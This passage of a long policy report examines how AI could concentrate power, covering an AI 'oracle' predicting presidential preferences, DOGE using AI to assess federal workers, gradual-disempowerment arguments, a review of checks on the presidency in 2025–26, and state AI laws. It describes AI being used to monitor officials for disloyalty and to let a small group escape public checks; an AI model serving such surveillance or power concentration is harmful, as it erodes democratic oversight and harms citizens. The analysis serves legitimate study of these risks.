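The fifth mechanism, which Rozenshtein considers the most dramatic, is direct presidential control of what agencies decide. The other four increase what the government can do, while this one determines who inside the government makes the choices.

Rozenshtein begins with Harry Truman's prediction about Dwight Eisenhower, the general about to succeed him. Eisenhower would sit at his desk giving orders, Truman said, "And nothing will happen." Nearly three million civilians work for the executive branch. One person cannot know what they are all doing, and officials who dislike an order can delay it, misread it or claim not to have understood it. Many conservative lawyers support the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president and that he must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein thinks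 this legal debate has always mattered less than the practical problem, because a president with the right to dismiss every official would still not know whom to dismiss.

AI could help a president identify disloyal federal employees. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body led at first by Elon Musk, asked federal employees to email a list of what they had done that week. Rozenshtein says in the lecture that DOGE used a free AI model from Meta to judge whether each person's work was essential. The same software could check every email and memo for signs of disloyalty, and federal employees have few privacy rights in their work messages. Rozenshtein was more cautious when the law professor Jack Goldsmith interviewed him in December 2025 for *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that he was relying on press reports and did not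 know how far DOGE had got.

Beyond watching people, he describes how engineers could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicted what the president would want. An official would then have to consult this "oracle" before adopting any policy. Even the most diligent president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the oracle would predict the president's view on wetland permits, labels for organic food and rural broadband. From time to time, White House staff would show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it where the president disagreed.

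Under this scheme, the 500 people in the tax example would all keep their jobs, and each could still refuse outright or call a reporter. But they could no longer resist the president quietly, such as by working slowly, reading an order narrowly or making decisions at a low level where nobody is looking. Officials resist in these ways much more often than they refuse publicly, because it is less risky.

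Among other objections, Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's preferences when those preferences change. He mentioned a disputed second strike on a boat in September 2025, during the American campaign against suspected drug smugglers from Venezuela. Donald Trump had said he would not have wanted the strike, but Rozenshtein thought Trump would have ordered it if he expected no bad publicity. If two experts on the presidency cannot agree on what the president wanted in such a prominent case, a model trained on his speeches might not do much better.

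He also doubted that the federal government was competent to build such a system in three to five years, and asked what would happen to the deliberation through which officials learn facts the president does not know. Rozenshtein conceded much of this, but said the oracle only has to serve the president better than his current employees do, and that even an executive 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal. As an easier case, he suggested a model that scored every asylum application and that the White House could make as strict or generous as it liked.

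That smaller claim is easy to believe, but it only shows that one check would weaken. The full oracle also seems to need more than the lecture implies. In the interview, Rozenshtein said that AI agents could then work for five to fifteen minutes at a time, and that controlling the bureaucracy would require agents that could plan over days, weeks or months. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own, but research inside an AI company is very different from running a government department.

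Goldsmith's hardest question was why any of this is bad, since the president is elected and the bureaucracy is not, and an official who delays a lawful order is frustrating the voters. Rozenshtein answers that people should imagine the other party's candidate holding the same power. He also thinks a balance of president, Congress and permanent officials expresses what the public wants better than one person can. He regards bureaucratic friction as a possible protection against tyranny, although he accepts that AI could make public services faster and less biased. Friction also delays good decisions, and someone who wants the government to correct an AI mistake quickly might welcome a president whose orders take effect the same day.

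### Concentration without a coup

In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that power can concentrate without anyone breaking the law. Large projects have always needed many people who find them at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. With AI workers, a small group could run a project on that scale without persuading anyone else. If a few companies had the best AI systems, and AI made it easy to turn money into labour, their owners could become rich enough to influence the government or ignore it.

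Hadshar also worries that people would lose the ability to understand what was happening. She expects the world to change so quickly that journalists and judges will need AI systems to filter information, and those systems may favour their owners. This would make the economic change harder to resist, because people who do not notice their influence shrinking will not organise to keep it.

In a December 2025 interview with Hadshar, Zershaaneh Qureshi objected that Americans who fought for decades to win the vote would never agree to give it up. Hadshar agreed that they would keep the vote. In the future she imagines, party insiders use AI systems from a few large companies to help choose candidates, so every candidate is acceptable to those companies. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best benefits. They are getting richer and have little reason to complain. A small group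 decides on foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear about both.

Almost everyone would lose power in such a world, including most of today's powerful people, which is a good reason to expect them to prevent it. Hadshar replies that events may move too fast, that a war or mass unemployment may distract people, and that high profits could make many of the losers comfortable enough not to object. She is not certain, and thinks many firms might end up with equally good AI, and that AI might make government more open or help people take part directly in more decisions. In a forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, she says it would be difficult for one person to end up in charge without a power grab, although the early stages might look like a slow weakening of checks and balances.

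### Why governments serve the people they need

The rest of the sceptics' case concerns people who never work for the government. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, argues that voting is the visible reason states serve their citizens, but that states' inability to function without them may matter more. A state needs willing soldiers to win wars and productive workers to raise tax revenue, so it builds schools and grants political rights. The paper argues that this pressure helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations after their authoritarian governments began investing in education. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed money and soldiers from the population.

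AI could remove several sources of this pressure at once. If AI systems did most of the work, a government would get most of its money by taxing the companies that owned them, much as a rentier state gets its money from oil. An automated army would have no soldiers who might refuse to shoot at a crowd because their relatives were in it. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help.

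Kulveit and his colleagues expect governments to automate even without bad intentions, because it is cheaper, it improves services, and rival countries are doing the same. A state with AI officials might have less crime, less petty corruption and shorter queues. Citizens could be happy with it for years before they wanted something the government did not want to give them.

The argument also undermines the common expectation that economic, cultural and political institutions will restrain one another. All of them have the same reason to replace people with AI, so they could all fail from the same cause, and adding more institutions of the same kind would not remove it.

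*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. Software engineers in Silicon Valley received free meals and laundry because companies badly needed them. AI that did their work better and more cheaply would remove the reason for the perks. Similarly, a government that pays for schools because educated people pay more tax would lose that reason if AI replaced those workers.

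Drago and Laine accept the common objection that some jobs will always need humans, since parents will want human teachers for their children, but they argue that the government would have less reason to pay for schools even if the teachers were human. To test their prediction, they suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5% in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share approaches the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%), governments will have much less need of ordinary taxpayers. Drago and Laine also say that the right technology and institutions could prevent this outcome.

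### A simple bargaining model

In a simple model of the leverage argument, citizens want something from a ruler, such as an election he expects to lose, and threaten to stop working until they get it. Let W be the share of national output they can withhold and C what the ruler would lose by giving in, as a share of the same output. He gives in if W is greater than C.

Suppose that giving in to citizens' demands would cost a ruler the equivalent of 10% of output. Workers' pay has been about 60% of American output for over a century, so we can use 60% as the amount they can withhold. Refusing would cost the ruler 60%, so he concedes. If AI did most of the work and citizens could withhold only 5%, refusing would cost him less than conceding, and he would refuse even if he were no worse a person than before.

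In practice, only some workers join a strike. If each worker accounts for an equal part of W, a share greater than C/W must take part.

| Output all workers could withhold | Share of workers who must strike before the ruler gives in (concession costs 10%) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 12% | 83% |
| 5% | No strike is large enough |

Organisers can sometimes persuade one worker in six to strike, but rarely five in six. So citizens could lose most of their leverage to automation while people still do a fair amount of the work.

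The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is that a strike can stop more output than workers' pay suggests. If nobody went to work today, far more than 60% of output would stop, because most machines are useless without people. Even if people later did only 5% of the work, they might still be able to shut down nearly everything if that 5% included repairing power lines and replacing broken chips. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks, and a group that controlled one would have great power until somebody automated it. But the group might be small, and its members could use the power for themselves.

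Economic growth could also make material concessions cheaper for a ruler. If the economy had grown tenfold, he might willingly pay every citizen a generous income, because it would take only a small share of his wealth. A fair election would still threaten his position, however rich the country became. This suggests that people could go on winning material demands long after they lost the power to win political ones. Hadshar's imagined voters, who choose between offers of benefits, are in roughly this situation.

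### Votes, officials and owners

In the model, people can exert power only by striking, but Americans would keep their votes, which do not depend on work. Most retired Americans could not strike, yet members of Congress are very reluctant to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that a group can have political power without economic leverage, and sceptics usually give it too little weight. But a pensioner's vote matters because officials count it honestly and the loser leaves office. Those rules depend on the cooperation of the human officials, judges and soldiers who enforce them.

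Property rights have a similar weakness. They limit the government because courts enforce them, and because governments that seize property scare off investors. If a few AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, it would still have good reason to protect their property, but less reason to protect a small shop or a family's house.

People would also still control the machines. Engineers run data centres, and officials decide what AI systems may do. Rozenshtein expects courts to keep requiring a human to appear for the government. Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president would let his secretaries of state and defence train their own AI systems because he would value their expertise, which would leave several people making decisions. However, the president could dismiss those secretaries.

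This objection is strong as long as automation is partial, and how strong it is depends on who the remaining people are. Five aides who owe their jobs to the president might each have a 1% chance of exposing an unlawful plan, which gives about a 5% chance that at least one of them would. If the five instead included a judge, an auditor who works for Congress and an engineer at a private company, and each had a 20% chance of speaking out, the chance of exposure would be about 67%. So a few people could still be a real check if the president had not chosen them and could not replace them.

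Finally, ordinary people might own the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that workers who lose their wages but hold shares in the companies that replace them could be richer than before. But it warns that they could still lose influence relative to whoever controls the fastest-growing part of the economy. It gives the example of the English landowning aristocracy, who were far wealthier than the new manufacturers when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to them. Even the best default outcome Drago and Laine expect is a richer, more unequal version of Norway, where almost everyone lives well but people born without capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

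If the government paid people an income from taxes on AI, they would depend on the government more than it depended on them. This would give the government economic leverage, and people might hesitate to protest against it. Shares would be safer, because officials could stop payments more easily than they could take shares away. But a strike stops production, whereas when a shareholder sells her shares, someone else owns them and the data centres keep running. Wide ownership would restore people's bargaining power only if the shares carried votes and enough small owners voted together.

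## How Well the Checks Have Restrained the Presidency in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and tested the limits of presidential power more often than any recent president, while his party held both houses of Congress. AI systems still did only a small part of the government's work, so these two years show how the checks perform before automation has had much chance to weaken them.

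### Tariffs

In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. He then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives the president broad powers over foreign trade and finance in an emergency. The tariffs included at least 10% on imports from every trading partner and up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Two of the three justices Trump had appointed were in the majority.

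Trump obeyed the ruling but turned to another law the same day. He ordered agencies to stop collecting the emergency tariffs and announced a new 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Section 122 allows a tariff of at most 15%, for at most 150 days unless Congress agrees to more, and IBISWorld's *Tariff Policy Update 2026* records that the new tariff expired on 24 July. By then the administration had opened dozens of investigations under Section 301 of the same Act, which could lead to further tariffs, according to the law firm Freshfields. The ruling therefore removed one legal basis for the tariffs but left the president free to look for others. Those other laws limited him more, because they capped the rate, set a deadline or required an investigation first.

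Refunding the tariffs was harder. The government had collected more than $166 billion, according to the accounting firm BDO, and on 4 March the Court of International Trade ordered customs officials to refund it. Two days later the court suspended the requirement to pay immediately, because officials had millions of import records to process. The law firm Becker reported that customs officials were building an automated refund system that might take 45 days. Only importers could claim refunds, so shoppers who had paid higher prices got nothing from the government.

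### Soldiers in American cities

Governors normally command the National Guard, the part-time military force of each state, but some laws let the president take it over. In June 2025, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, Trump took control of 4,000 California Guard soldiers under a law that allows this when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States." A district judge ruled against him, but three appeals judges let the deployment continue and said courts owed the president great deference. That autumn another panel of the same court followed their precedent when it suspended an order against troops in Portland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), the Portland panel relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false.

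In October 2025 Trump sent National Guard soldiers to Chicago, but lower courts blocked their deployment. On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to lift the block. The majority in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) thought "regular forces", in the statute Trump relied on, probably meant the army. If so, the president must have legal authority to enforce the law with the army, and then find that the army cannot do it, before he can use the Guard under that statute. Congress has forbidden using the army to enforce the law in most circumstances. Justice Samuel Alito objected that Illinois had given up this argument in the lower courts and made it only after the justices asked about it.

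Eight days later Trump announced that he was removing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. He claimed the soldiers had greatly reduced crime there and said federal forces would return, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form", according to JURIST's *Trump pulls National Guard out of Chicago, Los Angeles, and Portland* (2026).

The Los Angeles case continued after the soldiers had left. On 23 October 2026 the same three judges who had first allowed the deployment ruled, by two votes to one, that it had been unlawful. One judge in the majority was a Trump appointee. The administration had tried to withdraw its appeal, and the third judge thought the court should have let it, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful*. California's attorney general accused the administration of trying to preserve its power to order another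 such deployment. The ruling will bind future panels of that court, which makes a repeat in California harder.

The president could still deploy troops within the country. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the Chicago decision did not cover the Insurrection Act, a much stronger law that lets the president use troops against rebellion or serious obstruction of federal law. He also warned that the ruling might lead presidents to send the regular army where they would once have sent the National Guard. In Washington, where the president commands the local Guard, soldiers remained on duty.

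### Blocking a policy for everyone

If a court can protect only the people who sue, the government can go on applying an unlawful policy to everyone else. Individual district judges had often prevented this with nationwide injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. The Supreme Court limited these injunctions on 27 June 2025 in *Trump v. CASA*, holding by six votes to three that Congress had probably not given judges the power to issue orders broader than the plaintiffs needed.

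The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) followed the 34 cases in which judges had already blocked a policy nationwide under the second Trump administration. In 19 of them (56%), the government still could not apply the policy anywhere a year after the decision, which some people had expected to cripple the courts. The original orders were still in force in 14 of these cases. In the other five, courts had stopped the policy nationwide by another route, such as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In most of the remaining 15 cases, higher courts had sided with the government, at least for the time being, or the plaintiffs had dropped their cases.

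Judges issued 34 nationwide injunctions in the five months before the ruling and 16 in the year after it. The decline may partly reflect fewer executive orders. Law professor Mila Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, argues that the ruling left several ways to win broad protection, and that the administration has consistently claimed the ruling went much further than it did.

The Trump order challenged in the *CASA* case never took effect. It told agencies to deny citizenship to babies born in the United States whose mothers were there unlawfully or temporarily and whose fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Lower courts kept blocking the order, and the Supreme Court struck it down on 30 June 2026 by six votes to three. Five justices held that the Fourteenth Amendment makes these children citizens, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, rejecting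 Trump's proposed limits* (2026).

### The power to dismiss

The president's biggest victory was over his power to fire officials. Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices fraud and monopolies, only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld these limits in 1935. Trump dismissed dozens of these officials anyway, because his lawyers considered the limits unconstitutional. The Court's emergency orders let him remove members of three other agencies while their cases continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

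On 29 June 2026, the Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the core of the unitary executive theory that Rozenshtein described, concluding that the president must be able to dismiss the commissioners at will because they use his power. On the same day, the Court kept Federal Reserve governors' protection from at-will dismissal, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

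Here the president broke the rule as the lower courts understood it, and the Supreme Court then changed the rule. Supporters of the decision can reply that voters elect the president but not the commissioners. Congress will struggle to rebuild this check. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests Congress could take powers away from the agencies, or forbid them to act without a minimum number of members. But Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a law that reduced his power over regulation, so Congress would have to override the veto.

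### Whether officials obeyed the judges

The administration promptly carried out the Supreme Court's rulings on tariffs and the Guard, but its record in the lower courts is worse. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026), a running study of court findings, records that the administration called up Guard soldiers from California and Texas for Portland in apparent violation of a judge's order, though she held nobody in contempt. According to an Associated Press review published by Fortune (2026), judges found that the administration had violated court orders in at least 31 lawsuits in the first 15 months of Trump's second term. That is about one in eight of the cases in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. This implies roughly 250 such cases, with no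 finding of a violation in about 220 of them.

Higher courts later sided with the White House in nearly half of the 31 cases. A White House spokeswoman said these decisions had overturned unlawful rulings and that the administration would keep complying with lawful ones. But the law requires the government to obey an order until a higher court lifts it. If the president's lawyers could decide which orders were lawful, the courts would not be much of a check on him.

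Violations of court orders were much more common in immigration detention. A detainee can file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, had counted 300 cases by 3 April. By late June, the legal publication Just Security had counted at least 740.

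Lawfare's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* includes a case in these totals only if a judge had ordered something specific and officials had not fully done it. Its researchers used an AI model to search court records and then checked each case themselves. Some violations were late documents, while in others officials released people late or moved them to another district after a judge had forbidden it. The known violations probably affect a small minority of the well over ten thousand petitions that detainees have filed since January 2025, though a tracker can find only violations that a judge noticed.

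In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, published a list of orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated. In an order that Just Security reproduced, he wrote that the agency had probably violated more orders that month than some agencies had in their whole existence. He warned that he might summon its acting director to court. Overloaded government lawyers, as well as defiance, may explain the violations, but the detainees stayed locked up either way. Even when a judge frees one person, officials can make the same mistake with the next.

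Judges also began to doubt what government lawyers told them. Courts normally presume that officials act in good faith, which limits the evidence that a plaintiff can demand. Just Security's study lists 90 cases, outside the wave of detention petitions, in which judges distrusted the government's information. "High deference is out; trust, but verify is in," one magistrate judge wrote. The list includes critical remarks as well as formal findings, so it is better evidence of judges' distrust than of proven lies. Because of this distrust, judges now examine the government's claims more closely, but they need more time to reach a decision.

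### Congress

The political scientist Steven Taylor thinks Congress has not constrained the executive "at all". In *Checks and Balances Will Not Save Us* (2026), he complains that the administration has refused to spend money that Congress approved and gone to war with Iran without congressional permission.

The spending dispute is over a loophole in a 1974 law, which requires a president who wants to cancel spending to ask Congress and lets him hold back the money for 45 days while Congress decides. If he asks less than 45 days before the fiscal year ends on 30 September, the money can expire before Congress votes. Trump did this in August 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and that September the Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it while a lawsuit continued. Politico, which Taylor cites, reported that he did it again in September 2026 to cancel $1 billion. If a president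 can do this every year, Congress loses some of its control over spending without any change in the Constitution.

Congress also failed to restrain the president on war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first week of March the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to stop the war, and the House voted 219 to 212 against another, both almost entirely along party lines. Levinson and Pildes would have predicted this result, since the president's party controlled Congress.

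A few more votes would not have been enough, however. In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, which let a simple majority in each house order troops home without the president's consent. A 1983 Supreme Court decision in an immigration case almost certainly made that provision invalid. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so he can continue a war with the support of slightly more than a third of one house.

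Taylor's "at all" is an overstatement. In January 2026 Congress refused most of the deep cuts Trump wanted to make to federal science agencies. In November 2025 members of the House used a discharge petition, which lets a majority force a vote against its leaders' wishes, to bring up a bill requiring the Justice Department to release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Trump had opposed the bill for months but dropped his opposition when he was about to lose. The House passed it 427 to 1, and he signed it. The department then missed the legal deadline for publishing all the files.

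Republicans in Congress put up some resistance to the president, but not much. They resisted when their voters cared strongly about the subject or their districts would lose money. They did much less when only the powers of Congress were at stake, although Madison had relied on ambition to make members defend those powers.

### People inside the government

The sceptics' case depends on officials who can refuse, and there are now fewer of them. Federal employment fell by about 327,000, or nearly 11%, between October 2024 and January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of those who left resigned or retired, many in return for several months' pay. The changes to job protection matter more than the fall in numbers, because a smaller workforce could still contain plenty of people willing to speak out.

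In February 2026 the government's personnel office completed a rule that lets the president move about 50,000 posts that influence policy into a new category. The rule forbids managers to dismiss these employees for their political views, but ends their right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' complaints about dismissal. The Supreme Court had already let Trump remove members of that board. The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked what would happen to the protections of ordinary civil servants, and the majority left the question open.

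Inspectors general, to whom an IRS employee must report a White House request for an audit, also lost protection in practice. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in his first week without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge held in September 2025 that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could have dismissed them again with 30 days' notice.

Some officials resisted anyway. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, admitted to a judge that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. The department suspended and then fired Reuveni. But his admission helped Abrego Garcia's lawyers, and the government brought their client back in June.

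The case against Letitia James, New York's attorney general, also shows how many people had to agree before the government could prosecute one of the president's opponents. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, lost his job after his office found too little evidence to charge her. Trump replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never prosecuted a case, and she soon obtained an indictment. A judge threw it out because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. The Justice Department tried again in December, and two grand juries of ordinary citizens refused to indict James. Siebert's refusal delayed the case by only a few weeks, but it alerted the public, as the refusals of 1973 did. The grand jurors could do more because the president had not chosen them and could not dismiss them.

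### What the democracy indices measure

Several organisations give American democracy a score each year, and the scores have fallen.

| Index | Who gives the ratings | Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | Country experts, usually five or more for each question | 0 to 1 | About 0.75 for 2024 | About 0.57 for 2025 |
| Freedom House, *Freedom in the World* | Analysts and outside advisers, on 25 questions | 0 to 100 | 84 for 2024 | 81 for 2025 |
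| Bright Line Watch | Several hundred American political scientists | 0 to 100 | 67 in November 2024 | 54 in September 2025 |

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, ranks countries on the quality of their elections and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. The United States fell from 20th to 51st in a single year. Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries since the 1970s, recorded a much smaller fall, partly because most of its questions concern matters such as free speech, religion and property, where little had changed.

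Critics say that such scores reflect the scorers' politics. Most American political scientists vote Democratic, and they may judge a Republican president more harshly for the same conduct. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert scores around the world with objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. The objective measures showed little decline in democracy over the previous decade, so Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have grown more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that they had looked for signs of this and found little.

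The objection has some merit for the American scores. Bright Line Watch's rating had fallen to 55 by February 2025, when Trump had been in office for a few weeks and the courts had decided almost nothing. It barely moved over the next seven months, so the experts were probably rating the president's behaviour more than the response to it. But political bias cannot explain the court findings, since Schiltz and many other judges who criticised the administration were appointed by Republican presidents. The V-Dem and Freedom House scores cover only 2025, so they leave out the tariff ruling, *Slaughter* and the Iran war.

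### Two readings of the record

Optimists can say that the system worked as intended. Courts stopped the president's main economic policy, sent soldiers home from three cities and upheld birthright citizenship, with the votes of judges he had appointed. Voters also pushed back, electing Democratic governors in New Jersey and Virginia in November 2025, and Taylor himself expected the midterms a year later to give Democrats the House and probably the Senate.

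This reading does not easily explain why hundreds of court orders were violated in detention cases, or why the violations continued after judges had condemned them. It also explains the Iran war badly, because Congress did not use its constitutional power to declare war. Elections may correct less than optimists hope. Only 97 of the 435 House districts lean less than five points towards either party, down from 164 in 2000, according to Cook Political Report figures quoted in a Fair Observer opinion article.

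The other reading is that the formal powers survive but restrain the president less in practice. Taylor thinks even a Democratic Congress would have fewer tools than many people hope, and he blames the design of the Constitution. The two-thirds requirement supports his view, since a party with 51 senators would need 16 more from the other side to override a veto or convict a president. It could hold hearings, withhold money and refuse to confirm his nominees, but it could not easily make him spend money or end a war.

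Taylor's pessimism fits the actions of Congress better than those of the courts. If court rulings no longer restrained the president, he would have had little reason to give up $166 billion in tariffs or to withdraw the Guard within eight days, and his lawyers would not have tried to drop the Los Angeles appeal before the judges could set a precedent. Taylor's view also makes the Federal Reserve's independence hard to explain, since Trump badly wanted control of it. The birthright ruling counts against the idea that the justices protected only what mattered to financial markets.

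The checks seem to have worked best against single, public decisions that harmed someone able to sue, such as an importer or a state. Truman's seizure of the steel mills was an earlier example. The checks worked worst when only Congress could act, or when officials made thousands of small decisions about people with little money or influence. An AI system that selected people for arrest or audit would also make many small decisions, and the courts had trouble controlling these in 2025 and 2026 even when human officials made them.

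## How American Institutions Have Handled Mistakes About AI So Far

By December 2026, American institutions had handled several disputes and accidents involving AI. People disagree about whether some of these were mistakes. The Pentagon, for example, still defends blacklisting Anthropic. But in each case we can still ask whether the people who objected could find out what had happened, hold someone accountable, get it reversed and keep it from happening again.

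### The attempts to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states and cities from enforcing almost any rule about AI for ten years, without setting federal rules in exchange. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how supporters renamed the ban a "temporary pause", shortened it to five years and limited it to states that accepted new federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, although Republicans controlled the chamber and passed the rest of the bill the same day.

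The Institute opposes such bans on historical grounds. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped the states from regulating fares, routes and services but left in place their laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning. Cities regulated electricity first, and states took over from 1907. Congress began regulating interstate sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on them. Nobody could have planned that division a few years after the first power stations opened. If states are free to act, the country can see which rules fail before it chooses a national one. The Institute concedes that a bad early rule can also become hard to remove.

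Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried to attach another one to the annual defence bill in November 2025, but withdrew it. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relied on lawsuits and withheld funding because it could not displace state laws by itself. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

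Federal pressure changed the outcome of AI legislation in at least one state and perhaps two. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

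Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. The legislature rewrote the law before any court ruled, and the governor signed the new version in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's politicians already had doubts about the 2024 law, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the rewrite. Even so, the federal government can weaken a state law by suing over it, without proving that federal law overrides it.

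The pressure had less effect elsewhere. New York's governor signed a major AI safety law eight days after Trump's order. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (June 2026) reported that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than they had the year before.

### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The governor vetoed a stricter 2024 bill that Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against.

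New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred (Hancock 2026, *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies this large. Illinois then passed SB 315, which combines parts of the California and New York laws and adds independent audits from 2028.

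The three laws are very similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all of them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI's chief strategist, Chris Lehane, calls this state-by-state route "reverse federalism". If enough states copy one another, their laws amount to a national standard that Congress never voted on. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants Congress to override the states. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that companies care more about who writes the rules than about what the rules contain.

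The similarity weakens the usual case for preemption, which is that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited about 1,200 state bills as evidence of chaos, but most bills never pass. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a count of 276 state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, of which only 33 regulate how private companies develop or use AI. The industry has a better argument that specific requirements can conflict. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, points out that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

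The laws also have gaps. California's definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in by an AI system might not count if nobody was hurt. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, which is slow compared with the pace of AI progress.

Congress could still replace all of this. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI developers for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states objected. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in a debate (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In July the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which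 would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers.

After the midterms, Trahan changed the plan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her outline of 19 November would make the federal law a floor, displacing weaker state laws and leaving stronger ones in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the change. A floor would make mistakes in the federal law easier to correct, because any state could pass a stronger law as soon as it noticed a problem, whereas under a ceiling it would have to wait for Congress.

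### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025, under a usage policy for government customers. That September, the department demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". By Anthropic's account, the company gave up all its restrictions except those against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* draws this chronology from the company's court petition.

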